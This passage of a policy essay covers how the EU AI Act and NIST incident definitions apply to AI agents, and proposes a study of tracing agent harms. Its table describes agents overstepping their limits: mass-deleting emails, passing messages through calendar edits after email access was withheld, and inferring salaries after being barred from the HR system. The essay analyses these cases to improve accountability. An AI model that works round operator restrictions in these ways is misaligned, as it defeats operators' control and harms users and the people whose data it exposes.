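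The Act assumes that a provider can assess a system before selling it. This assumption holds less well for agents, because an agent with memory may behave differently after months of use. The Act distinguishes changes that the provider anticipated from a "substantial modification", which can require a new assessment. If nobody can trace how the agent's behaviour changed, the provider can't show which kind of change occurred. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour changes untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

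This is a legal interpretation, and in early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents that would confirm or contradict it. A chatbot with memory can drift too, so the problem is not unique to agents. Nannini and colleagues' practical advice is more clearly specific to agents. They tell providers to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A plain chatbot would have almost no external actions to list.

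### Harm done with permission

Extending old rules may not be enough for incident reporting. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the federal definition of a security incident, which refers to harm "without lawful authority", doesn't fit an authorised agent. Anthropic adds that the definition also requires a threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and that agents can cause harm without one.

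NIST's other documents leave the same gap. According to Anthropic, all seven examples in NIST's incident-response guidance begin with "an attacker". NIST's draft guidance on misuse excludes accidental harm. A 2024 draft of its profile for generative AI named badly specified goals as a risk, but the final version omitted that risk.

The term "control incident", described earlier, is meant to close this gap. It refers to a significant uninstructed action that breaches the operator's limits. Three examples in an Anthropic filing, made seven months before NIST, NSA and CISA introduced the term, show the range of actions it covers.

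| What the agent does | Does the old definition fit? | Is it a control incident? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes all of last month's emails and every email from one person, when the user meant only emails that were both | No: the user gave it permission to delete | Probably not, because the user asked for a deletion |
| Has no email access, so it passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation | Arguably not: it had permission to edit the calendar | Only if the operator meant to forbid messages and not just one tool |
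| Is barred from the HR system, so it works out salaries from other files | Arguably not: it had permission to read every file | Only if the operator meant to protect salaries and not just one system |

In the first case, suppose 400 emails arrived last month, 250 emails came from the named person, and 20 emails belong to both groups. The user wanted to delete only those 20, but the agent deletes all 630 emails in either group. Anthropic's wording of the request favours the agent's reading, so a human assistant could easily have made the same mistake. The salary case also has a precedent, since database designers have long worried about people combining permitted records to infer a secret.

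The new category helps most when operators state which outcomes, as well as which tools, they forbid. If an operator only removes the email tool, an investigator has to guess whether the calendar message broke a rule. Adding a category to existing guidance still extends the old framework, so the test case supports extension. But the first example falls outside both definitions, even though a company could lose years of correspondence that way.

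### Tracing harm to someone who can answer for it

Definitions also determine what evidence anyone collects. If companies record only attacks, their records will suggest that authorised agents do little harm.

A better study would ask a varied group of companies to record, for a year, every costly action by an agent that its user or operator didn't want, whatever the cause. The companies would also record mistakes by employees who followed a chatbot's advice. Half of the companies, chosen at random, would adopt the extended controls: separate identities, short-lived tokens, recorded delegation and approval only for selected actions. Independent investigators would then try to establish who authorised each action, whose permissions the agent used, who could have stopped it and who bore the cost.

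The results would be easier to apply elsewhere if developers disclosed which of these controls their products support. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Wallsten and Oh Lam list among the filings to NIST, would be a good place to publish that information.

If investigators could answer all four questions in nearly every case at the companies with extended controls, and losses there fell to about the level in the chatbot cases, existing frameworks would be enough once organisations applied them to agents. If tracing failed mainly where one company's agent called another's, a shared standard for delegation might solve the problem without new laws. The case for new legal duties would be strongest if investigators could trace every step and found that the model provider, the agent's developer and the deployer had all followed the rules, yet a customer had lost money and none of them had to repay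 it.
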